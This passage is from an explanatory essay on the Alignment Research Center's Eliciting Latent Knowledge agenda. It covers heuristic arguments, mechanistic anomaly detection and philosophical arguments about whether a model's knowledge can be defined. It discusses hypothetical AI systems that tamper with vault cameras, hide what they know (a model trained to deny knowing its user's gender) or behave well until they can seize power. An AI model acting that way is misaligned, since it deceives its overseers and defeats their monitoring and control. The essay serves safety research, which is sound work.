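All this requires a formal notion of explanation. Proof is too strict, because nobody expects to prove from the weights of a large network that its forecasts will show a diamond staying in place. ARC wants something looser, which it calls a heuristic argument. *Research update towards a law of iterated expectations* describes a heuristic estimator, G, as a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. Like a proof checker, G assesses the arguments people give it and doesn't look for its own.

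For example, one could estimate the sum of 20 digits: the sixth digit after the decimal point in the square root of each whole number from 101 to 120. With no arguments, the best guess is 20 × 4.5 = 90. An argument that computes the digit for √101 gives 5, so the estimate rises to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A second argument shows that the digit for √102 is 4, and the estimate falls back to 90. Unlike a proof, each argument can be good and still leave the estimate open to revision.

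To detect anomalies, let L(x) be the predictor's loss on input x. Developers look for a set of arguments Π that explains why the average loss on the training data is low, which means that

G(average of L(x) over the training data | Π)

is low. They then estimate the loss on a new input x* from the same arguments:

G(L(x*) | Π)

If the real loss is low but this estimate is high, the usual reasons don't explain the success, and they flag x*.

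No one has yet found a satisfactory G. ARC's researchers think a good estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors, since it should already have corrected any it could foresee. They tried to make this an exact requirement, but rejected their proposal because it had difficulties even with two fairly simple mathematical problems. So ARC has in effect replaced one undefined word, "know", with another, "explain". That may still be progress, because researchers can check an estimator's guesses against the correct numbers, but have no similar way to check a claim about what a network knows.

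### Normal cameras and unusual defences

A more serious kind of false alarm occurs when the AI protects the diamond in a new way. Filan imagined the devil turning up and demanding that the AI play him at chess for the diamond. If the AI wins, the diamond stays in the vault for a reason that never came up in training. Xu replied that the diamond should appear on camera for the normal reason but can be in the vault for any reason.

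To separate the two, ARC suggests looking for the latest common cause of several sensor readings, such as those from a camera and a pressure plate. As before, the explanation has to account for nearly all of the agreement between them in training. It must now also explain why the camera's reading looks normal in the new case and, separately, why the plate's does. Developers look for an explanation that meets these requirements but doesn't explain why the two readings agree in the new case.

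If a clever new defence stopped the thief, any explanation of the camera reading has to include how the defence kept the diamond safe. The explanation already includes how a safe diamond makes the sensors agree, because that was needed to explain the training data. It therefore explains the agreement, and the plan passes. If the thief tampered with both sensors, an explanation can cover each reading separately and leave out the fact that tampering makes them agree, so the plan fails.

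ARC thought this was plausible but set it aside until it had a better account of explanation. It's also unclear what it means for a single case to show a correlation, since correlations normally describe many cases.

### Mechanisms that nobody can tell apart

Even a perfect definition of explanation wouldn't help if no efficient procedure could tell tampering from the normal mechanism. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explores this problem with the Fermat test, which checks whether a number n is prime. The test raises a smaller number a to the power n, divides the result by n, and compares the remainder with a. With a = 2, 7 passes because 2⁷ = 128 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, but 9 fails because 2⁹ = 512 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 9.

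Every prime passes the Fermat test for every a, but so do a few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560, which is 561 − 1. Someone who used the test to search for a "prime" with some unusual property could end up with a Carmichael number.

In the analogy, passing the test corresponds to footage that looks good, primes to good outcomes, and Carmichael numbers to tampering. Mathematicians didn't find efficient tests that separate the two kinds of number until the 1970s. Training might likewise produce a predictor that forecasts good-looking footage for both good outcomes and tampering, and there might be no practical way to learn a test that separates them. ARC had no example of two clearly different mechanisms that nobody could efficiently tell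 apart. Even so, it gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of "different mechanisms are always distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

Such a predictor could help an AI tamper competently with the cameras without, in some sense, knowing whether the footage was genuine. Under ARC's success condition for ELK, a wrong answer from the reporter wouldn't count as a failure, because the predictor doesn't know the answer either. ARC warned against being reassured by this while "knowledge" remains vague, because people could dismiss any failure they didn't understand as something the model didn't know. One of ARC's fallback plans is to define knowledge formally, which it had hoped to avoid, and then check that dangerous AI systems do know when they are tampering.

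### Is this just a definition of "know"?

A commenter on Christiano's post objected that the approach is unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a predictor that correctly predicts the diamond will look safe and knows that it is not safe, while the usual explanation still applies. The commenter argued that the last two conditions conflict, because knowing about the danger rules out the usual explanation. In the commenter's view, ARC had simply defined "the predictor knows P" as "there is a mechanistic explanation of its outputs that starts from P in its model of the world", and then declared ELK solved because one can search through explanations.

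Christiano replied that the plan could fail in ordinary ways, since ARC might never find a suitable notion of explanation or an efficient way to find explanations. He conceded that the plan also depends on a fuzzier philosophical claim, which is that the model doesn't know anything strange is happening if every small heuristic argument that explains its behaviour in training also applies to the current input.

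He denied that this is true by definition. Researchers could look for a model that intuitively knows the difference between two mechanisms when no heuristic argument separates them. They could also leave out the word "know" and look for a model that carries out a complex plan to tamper with sensors when no heuristic argument distinguishes the tampering from its normal behaviour. If ARC's algorithms ever work, researchers can try them on real cases of tampering.

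Christiano seems right that the claim could turn out to be false. But the first search, like ARC's seven signs, relies on people's intuitions about what a model knows, and the second does without a definition of knowledge.

The definition the commenter attributed to ARC is also more ambitious than an anomaly detector, whose alarm shows only that the footage looks safe for an unusual reason, not where the diamond has gone. Both the definition and the detector miss anything the predictor has inferred that doesn't affect the footage, as does ARC's requirement that a fact lower the loss.

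In one case, though, the definition works better than the detector. Cywiński and colleagues trained a model to hide its user's gender, and it denied knowing the gender throughout training, so another denial would not be anomalous. But any good explanation of its answers to health questions would have to include the user's gender, so by the commenter's definition the model knows it.

### Alien concepts

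Other commenters worried that the usual explanation might still apply after the diamond was gone. A mechanistic explanation refers to circuits in the network, and some of these may behave like a belief that objects persist, but only on the training data. Or the predictor may use a diamond-like concept that people would reject if they understood it. A thief could then exploit the difference between this concept and ours while the usual explanation still applied.

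Christiano was willing to assume that the predictor's concepts are as strange as possible, but he couldn't turn the worry into a concrete counterexample. He asked what would make the footage look normal in such a case. If the predictor expects normal footage and is wrong, developers can correct it with more training data. If it is right because a thief has arranged the scene, he expected its computation to use some mechanism that the training data didn't require. An explanation that left out this mechanism would fail on the new case, which is enough to raise an alarm. He admitted that settling the matter would require a better notion of explanation.

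His reply is weakest where the predictor draws fewer distinctions than people do. Suppose it has a single concept that covers both diamonds and another stone that affects every sensor in the same way, and a plan slowly turns the diamond into that stone. The predictor's computation might not change, so there may be nothing to detect. An honest reporter couldn't report the swap, so this wouldn't count as a failure to elicit what the predictor knows, but the owners would still lose their diamond. The problem would be less serious if capable models tended to form the same concepts as people.

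### Matolcsi's obstacles

David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, is more pessimistic. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, he imagines a robber who sends nanobots to steal the diamond, and an AI that shoots them down with nanobots of its own. He finds it hard to believe that a detector could treat this as normal and still flag tampering. His former colleagues expect only outlandish events to cause such false alarms, but he suspects that an unfamiliar drill might cause one. He isn't sure that this is a real disagreement, because nobody has an algorithm to argue about.

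According to Matolcsi, ARC's proposed solution to the problem relies on tampering being fragile. If we delete half the actions in an honest plan, the thief may get the diamond, but the cameras will still agree. Deleting half the actions in a plan to tamper with the cameras may leave one camera showing a diamond and another showing an empty pedestal. Developers could therefore use the predictor to check what would happen if the AI took only some of a plan's actions, and reject the plan if the predicted footage is contradictory.

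Matolcsi thinks this is clever but sees several difficulties:

- A plan with 30 actions has 2³⁰ subsets, which is more than a billion, although an efficient search might avoid trying them all.
- An AI could hire people to do the tampering. Deleting parts of its plan may then stop the whole operation or leave it intact, without ever producing contradictory footage.
- A thief may attack the cameras while the AI defends them. If we delete half of the AI's defences, the thief fakes half the cameras, and the test rejects an honest plan. ARC accepts that this is a weakness and has no solution.

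One possible response is to delete parts of the explanation, such as the step from hiring someone to one camera being faked, instead of deleting actions. But an honest plan's success also depends on facts such as gravity being constant, and Matolcsi has no idea what the predicted footage would look like if that part of the explanation were deleted.

He also considers an easier problem, safe distillation, in which it is clear what counts as an anomaly. Developers have a slow model they trust and a fast one they don't, and want to detect when the fast model's answer differs from the slow model's. Suppose the slow model plays chess by searching every line of play to the end, while the fast one is a strong neural network. They often choose the same move, but Matolcsi can't imagine how anyone would match the network's activations to parts of the exhaustive search. If he is right, a precise definition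 of an anomaly wouldn't be enough to detect anomalies.

ARC hoped that the same method would catch an AI that behaves well only until it can seize power. Xu discussed an AI that checks the date every day and turns on people from day 50, but whose training covered only the first 40 days. The explanation of its good behaviour includes the fact that the check always gave the same result, so a different result on day 50 is an anomaly. Xu admitted that the same reasoning might also flag the first day of a new year. Matolcsi adds that such an AI could be acting for its usual reason even when it attacks, since it has always done whatever would help it gain power later. Whether the attack counts as an anomaly then depends on how finely we describe the AI's reasons, and he sees no reason to expect a description that catches the attack without constant false alarms.

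He finds all these obstacles less worrying than the fact that nobody knows what the algorithms would look like. Existing experiments use much simpler detectors. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that new detectors based on attribution patching did not consistently beat ordinary ones that looked only at activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), a paper with the same title as Matolcsi's post, found that detectors worked very well on quirky models only some of the time.

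Christiano had suggested some more natural tests. For example, a character in a story might answer a factual question wrongly because the language model writing the story doesn't know the answer, or because the model treats the character as not knowing it. A detector given examples of only the first kind of mistake should classify the second as different.

### ARC's programme in 2026

By 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had largely set anomaly detection aside. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists it as an optional part of the agenda that is mostly "on the back burner". According to the paper, nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and its writer says he couldn't begin to explain how it would work. ARC still refers readers to the 2021 report on ELK for its broader agenda, but its current work is on predicting what networks will do.

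That work centres on a conjecture called the Matching Sampling Principle. Sampling estimates a network's average output by running it on many random inputs. The conjecture is that, for any type of network, some method that analyses the computation itself does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type. ARC has a method that beats sampling for one simple type. Trained networks are harder because they aren't random, so ARC plans to record each piece of structure as it forms during training and give this record to the estimation method.

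One of ARC's reasons for watching training comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing more than running it would. If a network's weights were equally opaque, no one could work out what it had learned by examining it after training. In 2022 Christiano expected that the weights and inputs would be enough to explain a model's behaviour. That may still be true in principle, but ARC now thinks that people will need the training history to find the explanation. ARC hopes that the estimator will gain each fact when the model learns it, so that people won't miss a dangerous plan because it relies on science they don't know.

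Christiano announced in *Returning to ARC* that he had returned as ARC's executive director. He describes its plan as two bets. He thinks the first, that everything a computation does has a good explanation, is very likely to be right. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding explanations for neural networks is tractable. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks it studies.

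Even if ARC's tools worked, they wouldn't automatically reveal what a model knows. In the comments on his announcement, Christiano explains that the tools would give a lower estimate of a chess program's chance of winning in games where it wasn't trying to win, but would never report that it wasn't trying. Similarly, developers could use the tools to estimate how likely they would be to find something horribly wrong if they investigated, and the estimate should jump when a model starts trying to take over.

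In the SmartVault, this could reveal a fake that an inspector would notice, but not one that would also fool the inspector. Christiano says such cases still require philosophical work on how to refer to the causes of people's observations, not just the observations themselves. He has spent little time on this recently because he expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all.

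## Arguments that no principled definition exists

Some critics doubt that anyone could define what a model knows. They draw on older arguments about what makes a word, such as "diamond", refer to one thing and not another. In the SmartVault example, they doubt that anything makes a particular pattern of activations refer to the diamond.

### When truth comes too easily

The logician's response to ARC's report, which also argued for eliciting beliefs instead of truths, begins with how people train a reporter. Its argument goes roughly like this:

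1. People can test a translation of the predictor's internal states only by checking whether it makes the answers they have already judged correct come out true.
2. If those answers are consistent and the network is large enough, many different translations make them all true.
3. These translations disagree about cases that nobody has judged.
4. Therefore nothing singles out one translation as the one that reports what the predictor knows.

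In logic, an interpretation assigns an object to each name and a set of objects to each predicate. Here the objects are parts of the network, and the reporter is a dictionary connecting English words to them. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every consistent set of sentences in standard first-order logic has an interpretation that makes them all true, and logicians have procedures for building one. Someone translating between two human languages can ask speakers of both whether the translation is right, but we can't ask the predictor whether the reporter's dictionary is right.

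Suppose the predictor has 20 possible states, and a teacher has judged whether the diamond is there in 12 of them. A dictionary entry for "the diamond is there" has to assign "yes" or "no" to all 20 states. Of the possible assignments, 2⁸ = 256 agree with all 12 judgments, and for each of the other eight states, half of these give "yes" and half give "no". Real networks allow far more assignments that agree with the teacher, because different prompts almost always produce different activations.

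A scrambled dictionary can even score higher than the correct one when a thief has fooled the teacher. More training cases and a penalty on complexity would rule out many scrambled dictionaries, but the response describes one that could remain, which it calls a "Gödelizer". This reporter works out what the teacher would say, then constructs an interpretation of the network that makes that answer true. It behaves like the human simulator, although each of its answers is technically a true translation.

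### Putnam's argument and Lewis's reply

Hilary Putnam used the same idea in the 1970s to argue that an ideal theory of the world, one that passed every test, couldn't be false. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) explains the argument with the example of a detective who uses the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders. The name gets its meaning this way because the detective's other words already have meanings. But if we tried to give all our words meanings at once, by stipulating that our whole theory is true, almost any world would contain enough objects to make the theory true under some interpretation.

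Putnam also had a simpler argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* illustrates with a reading of "A cat is on a mat". In the actual world, "cat" refers to cherries on this reading and "mat" refers to trees, yet the sentence is true in exactly the same possible worlds as before. The easiest way to get such a result is to swap objects systematically. Let π be the swap, c the object a name refers to, and F the set of objects a predicate applies to:

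c is in F if and only if π(c) is in π(F)

If we swap the object a name refers to for another, and make the same swap in the set of objects the predicate applies to, the sentence keeps its truth value. We could therefore read "diamond" as referring to the predictor's representation of an egg, as long as we adjusted every other word to match.

That is a puzzle about reference, but it does no harm in the SmartVault because the overseers would get the same answer to every question under either reading, even in cases they can't check. They should worry about dictionaries that match the right one only on the cases people have judged.

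Lewis concluded that something besides the truth of our theory must limit what our words refer to. Putnam had already objected that any proposed limit is "just more theory", because we can write it down, add it to the theory, and reinterpret its words too. Lewis replied that an interpretation has to conform to the limit itself, not just make a description of the limit true.

This difference matters in practice for ELK. Developers could train a reporter to say "my answers depend on what the predictor worked out about the diamond", but a scrambled dictionary could make that sentence true by giving "depend" a new meaning. If developers instead alter the predictor's activations and check whether the reporter's answers change as they should, reinterpreting words will not help the reporter pass.

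According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers seem to side with Lewis, though it is an open question whether newer versions of Putnam's argument escape his reply. Lewis is right about trained networks, because people can examine a network's computation as well as its answers, so the first premise is false. We don't yet know whether also examining the computation leaves only one acceptable reading.

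Lewis proposed that some things are more eligible than others to be what a word refers to, because their boundaries follow real similarities in nature. The class of silver things is more eligible than the class of green things, and both are far more eligible than a random collection. On his view, the right interpretation balances the eligibility of the referents against how much of our theory comes out true. Williams (2005) argues that this proposal is well motivated but has severe limitations. In the vault example, Lewis's proposal would count against reading "diamond" as "diamond, or fake installed on a Tuesday". It would be less effective at ruling out "whatever people would take for a diamond", which may be a fairly natural category for a predictor that models people.

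### Whether causal structure narrows the readings

Another reply, which Demski considered for ELK, is that a reading should match the network's causal structure. In a computer simulation of a hurricane, changing the stored air pressure changes later values much as a real change in pressure would affect the storm. We might therefore find where a network represents a hurricane by looking for computations with the right pattern of causes and effects.

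Demski saw that this fails when a network reasons about events instead of simulating them in order. If the predictor infers from a flicker on camera that somebody cut a cable earlier, its representation of the flicker causes its representation of the cut cable, even though the cut caused the flicker in the world. He then considered having the reporter change the predictor to represent some hypothetical event, and checking whether its other answers changed in a causally plausible way. But a bad reporter could use part of the predictor as a notepad, recording the hypothetical event there and then answering as a person would if told about it.

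Interpretability researchers have a more exact version of the causal test, called causal abstraction. They propose a simple algorithm and a map φ that converts a layer's activations into separate blocks of numbers, one for each of the algorithm's variables. They run the network on two inputs, copy one variable's block from the second run into the first, apply the inverse of φ to get ordinary activations, and let the network finish the first run. The network counts as implementing the algorithm if its output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap, for every variable and pair of inputs.

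Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any reversible function, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it, under four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
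- The network is large enough, and its layers are in a suitable order, to fit the algorithm's steps.

The proof works roughly because each input produces different activations, so φ can identify the input and write the value of each of the algorithm's variables into that variable's block. When a swap creates a combination of values that no input would produce, the inverse of φ can map it to activations that produce the output the algorithm requires. If we allowed such maps in the SmartVault example, we could conclude that a predictor computes where the diamond is before generating the footage, even if it doesn't.

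Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. One task was to complete a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other. With a map made from a small reversible neural network, untrained language models matched the proposed algorithm 100% of the time after swaps. Such maps also aligned the algorithm, though less accurately, with small models that were fully trained but never learned the task. With a map that could only rotate the activations, the match was close to perfect only in a fully trained model. The more powerful map was evidently implementing the algorithm itself, as overly powerful probes do.

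Defining knowledge by causal structure is a problem because the result depends on which maps we allow. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. They note that their theorem proves only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that the learned map would work on new inputs.

### Generalisation, simplicity and history

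Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, base a defence on that gap. They compare the theorem to Putnam and John Searle's old worry that almost any physical object implements almost any computation. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm whenever some map exists, but deny that every such claim explains much. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do with new inputs and after further training.

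In their example, a child sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. One explanation is that the child first decides whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. If so, the child should also be able to do the task when one pair consists of arrows instead of faces. A contrived map fitted to the original pictures gives no reason to expect that.

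The same standard would help with the vault. Developers could find a reading using one kind of tampering and test it on another. Most of the 256 dictionaries in the earlier example would fail, because agreeing with the teacher in 12 states doesn't make a dictionary likely to be right in the others. The test would be much better at eliminating these accidental readings than at eliminating the human simulator, which reads the predictor's representation of people's opinions and would pass as long as people understood the tampering.

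A simplicity criterion has the same weakness. Penalizing length rules out dictionaries that list states one by one, since they grow with every case and a good translation doesn't. But a program that predicts what a person would say may still be shorter than one that converts an alien description of the vault into human terms.

Geiger and colleagues therefore want to restrict maps to those that suit how a system works and learns. Rotations and other linear maps seem reasonable to them for large language models, because they know of no variable that a pretrained one has been shown to store non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do store some variables non-linearly. They expect the right restriction to vary between kinds of system and between tasks, so it can't serve as a universal definition.

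The logician responds by appealing to the history of training. "Neptune" refers to Neptune partly because astronomers gave the planet that name in 1846 and later speakers passed it on. History can distinguish structures that look the same, such as unlabelled models of the solar system and an atom. If developers knew that a network was about to train on pictures of cats, they could watch for a cat-detecting circuit to form and follow it through later training. This is similar to ARC's current plan to record structure as it forms, though ARC would use the record to explain the network's behaviour.

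A feature's training history can't show which of two things the feature represents if the two always occurred together in training. For example, if the training footage never includes a convincing fake diamond, even a perfect record of how the feature formed won't show whether it represents diamonds or things that look like them.

### Several equally good interpretations

The second argument is about beliefs:

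1. A system believes whatever the best interpretation of it credits it with believing.
2. Several interpretations may be equally good, even given all the evidence.
3. These interpretations may disagree about whether the system believes that the diamond is gone.
4. In that case there is no fact about whether it believes this.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, traces the idea to philosophers who asked how we could understand a complete stranger. W. V. Quine imagined translating an unknown language from scratch. Donald Davidson wanted to work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone. Daniel Dennett later developed a related approach that explains a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. David Lewis allowed the interpreter to use all the physical facts about the person.

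Even if we observe every choice an agent makes, its behaviour may not determine what it believes. Suppose an AI guarding a vault can bolt only one of two doors, and a thief will try one of them. The table gives two interpretations of the AI.

| Interpretation | Door | Credence that the thief is there | How bad a theft through it would be | Expected loss if unbolted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left | 0.8 | 100 | 80 |
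| A | Right | 0.2 | 100 | 20 |
| B | Left | 0.5 | 160 | 80 |
| B | Right | 0.5 | 40 | 20 |

Interpretations A and B both imply that the AI will bolt the left door. New evidence about the thief changes the ratio between the two expected losses equally in A and B, so they still predict the same choice of door. But the AI thinks the thief is probably on the left under only one of the interpretations.

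This problem is smaller for the predictor, because we know what its training rewards. But if it forecasts normal footage, it could believe either that the diamond is safe or that somebody has looped the camera.

Chalmers thinks researchers can do better with AI systems because they can inspect and change the computation. He describes a network that learned to play the board game Othello, where a probe could read from the network's activations whether a certain square held a black piece. When researchers altered the activations to represent a white piece there, the network chose moves that suited a white piece. This result rules out many interpretations that would fit the network's ordinary moves. He accepts that theories based on how a system uses its states often leave "many indeterminacies", and notes that philosophers increasingly combine them with theories based on the information the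 states carry.

In some cases, it is unclear whether a model believes something. Chalmers discusses experiments in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model gave travel advice consistent with that location, but it didn't name the Eiffel Tower when a prompt mentioned Rome first and asked for a tower there. Even after describing everything the model does, we can still be unsure whether it believes that the tower is in Rome.

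What a system's states are about may also depend on its surroundings. Putnam imagined a planet where people exactly like us use the word "water" for a different liquid, and many philosophers accept that their word therefore has a different meaning. By the same reasoning, two identical networks might differ in what they know if one was trained on footage of diamonds and the other on footage of indistinguishable glass. Their weights and activations would be the same, so no test of the networks alone could reveal the difference.

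Chalmers suggests including the environment in the interpretation when we know enough about it, and otherwise using descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here". This approach should be enough for most safety questions. For example, the vault's owners could ask about "the stone that was on the pedestal this morning".

Demski thought that imagining an interpreter who knows all the facts hides part of the problem, because we would first have to decide what form those facts take. He preferred to imagine one limited agent, Alice, interpreting another, Bob. Alice can compare Bob's beliefs only with her own, and she may be wrong. To compare them, she has to translate his point of view into shared terms, as when we replace "on my left" with "to the west". A reporter would have to do the same for a predictor that knows the world only through its sensors. Demski was unsure what makes such a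 translation good, but he didn't conclude that no good one exists.

### When the model lacks the concept

The third argument comes from another critic of ARC's report:

1. A capable predictor may describe the world in terms very unlike ours.
2. It can know something about the diamond only if "diamond" is a natural concept both for it and for us.
3. Some predictors may have no such concept.
4. For those predictors, nothing natural distinguishes the direct translator from the human simulator, so ELK has no solution.

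The critic adds that the concept must be useful to the predictor for roughly the same reasons it is useful to us, but mentions a possible counterexample involving two ways of tracking the footballer Lionel Messi. A hidden GPS device is useful because he moves continuously, so his current position limits where he can be in a minute. Searching the internet is useful because it reveals his fixtures and his private life. The critic still maintains that ELK is unsolvable if the reasons differ.

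That seems too strong. Both methods can answer the question "Is Messi in Paris?" The GPS device stores only coordinates, but anyone with a map can convert them, even if the device has no concept of Messi or Paris. Likewise, a predictor that tracks atoms may determine where the diamond is without grouping any atoms into a diamond. The difficulty is then how much work the conversion takes, which is a matter of degree.

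The argument is more convincing when the predictor treats diamonds and good fakes identically, because no conversion can recover the difference. But then the predictor doesn't know whether the stone is real, so the reporter has no such knowledge to elicit.

An exchange in the comments on ARC's announcement shows how hard this can be to apply. A reader proposed matching a machine's states with a person's by comparing the observations each would predict. Christiano asked about a vault where someone has connected the camera to a box that shows whatever a person would expect to see. The proposal would treat that state as identical to one where the diamond is safe. The reader answered that the model then has no latent knowledge of the difference. Christiano replied that the model knows about the tampering because the model caused it and had to reason about it to predict how the vault would reach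 that state.

Christiano has the stronger argument, because overseers want to know what the AI worked out while making the forecast. The last state alone can leave out the theft, so a test of what a model knows should cover its whole computation.

He also expected that in strange situations a translation would usually lose important details, which would look like noise to people, rather than fail to apply. The reporter's answer could then be correct in what it included but still mislead by omitting those details.

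For such cases, the logician's response suggests that the reporter check its answer against the different ways people might later refine their vocabulary, and raise an alert if the answer varies. The jade that turns from jadeite into nephrite would trigger the alert, because "the jade is still there" becomes false if people later use "jade" only for jadeite. The reporter must not adopt the refined vocabulary without telling anyone. Suppose people call a bottle of moonshine "water" because they don't yet distinguish the two, and a thief replaces it with real water. A reporter using the refined meaning would truthfully say that the water is still there, and its listeners would wrongly think the original liquid was still in the bottle.

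### Vague words with clear cases

A word can lack an exact definition and still have clear uses. Lewis accepted moderate indeterminacy, in which rival interpretations have a lot in common. "Mass" in Newton's physics may refer equally well to either of two quantities that later physicists separated, but the Earth has more mass than an apple on either reading. He rejected only radical indeterminacy, in which nothing settles what words refer to.

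This is a good answer to the arguments from interpretation and missing concepts, which show at most that some questions about a model's knowledge have no definite answer. The model that uses its user's gender while denying that it knows the gender is a clear case on any reasonable reading. The argument that every reading is acceptable needs a separate answer, because if it were right there would be no clear cases. The answer is that interventions and tests on new cases can rule out readings that merely fit the teacher's answers.

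In his reply to Demski, Christiano wrote that ARC's account of knowledge "definitely isn't well-defined" and called this the main way in which ELK is not well defined. He wanted to fix this, but suspected that progress on clear cases would resolve most of the ambiguity.

He added that the situation is reversed for people who argue that ELK is impossible, because their arguments often depend on cases where it isn't clear whether the model knows. One clear failure is enough to reject a training method, but a critic who wants to show that every method fails has to describe a predictor that no reporter could translate. The stranger that predictor is, the easier it is to deny that it knew the answer. The argument from missing concepts has this weakness. Friedl and colleagues avoid it in their theorem by assuming that the AI's picture of the world has the same variables as the world itself.

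The vagueness can protect ELK's supporters too, as ARC itself warned. A fair test would need both sides to agree, before seeing the reporter's output, on whether the model knew the answer.

### What critics and defenders propose to do

The logician's response recommends making ELK a project to automate interpretability. Experts would explain small parts of a network, developers would train the reporter on those explanations, and the work would gradually progress to questions about the diamond. The reporter would then have to use information about how the network works, which it needn't do if people mark only its answers about the vault. The response acknowledges that interpretability has a long way to go and that the reporter would copy the experts' systematic mistakes. The reporter would also learn the experts' choice of maps, so the training data would reintroduce the problem that Sutter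 and colleagues identified.

Chalmers's related long-term goal is "thought logging", in which a system would record an AI's most important beliefs, goals and credences over time. He emphasises that the type of attitude matters. A feature that represents a missing diamond could be part of a belief that the diamond is missing, a goal of removing it or a supposition made while considering a plan. Existing probes are mostly designed to detect belief-like states, and researchers have to specify in advance which claim to test, so probes alone couldn't produce such a log.

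Another option is to stop looking for a single notion. Chalmers thinks there are several notions of belief and that arguments over which is the real one are partly about words. He would let researchers design new categories for AI systems, which needn't imply that the systems have minds. Demski agreed with a commenter that people use "knowledge" differently in different contexts and sometimes say they "knew" something false. He thought the useful question for ELK was which notion matters for reducing the risk from AI.

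That is a sensible way to choose, but it gives developers some freedom to pick a notion that makes their model look honest. They should have to choose before they test the model.

Christiano preferred to keep working on the original problem. He was much more comfortable using ARC's definitions to judge a particular counterexample than treating them as formal definitions. Demski argued that a solution might follow fairly easily from a good definition of knowledge, and Christiano agreed that this was a reason to look for one. Christiano knew of no case that seemed impossible. If somebody found one, he wanted to refine the problem statement openly instead of quietly limiting ELK to the cases that can be solved.
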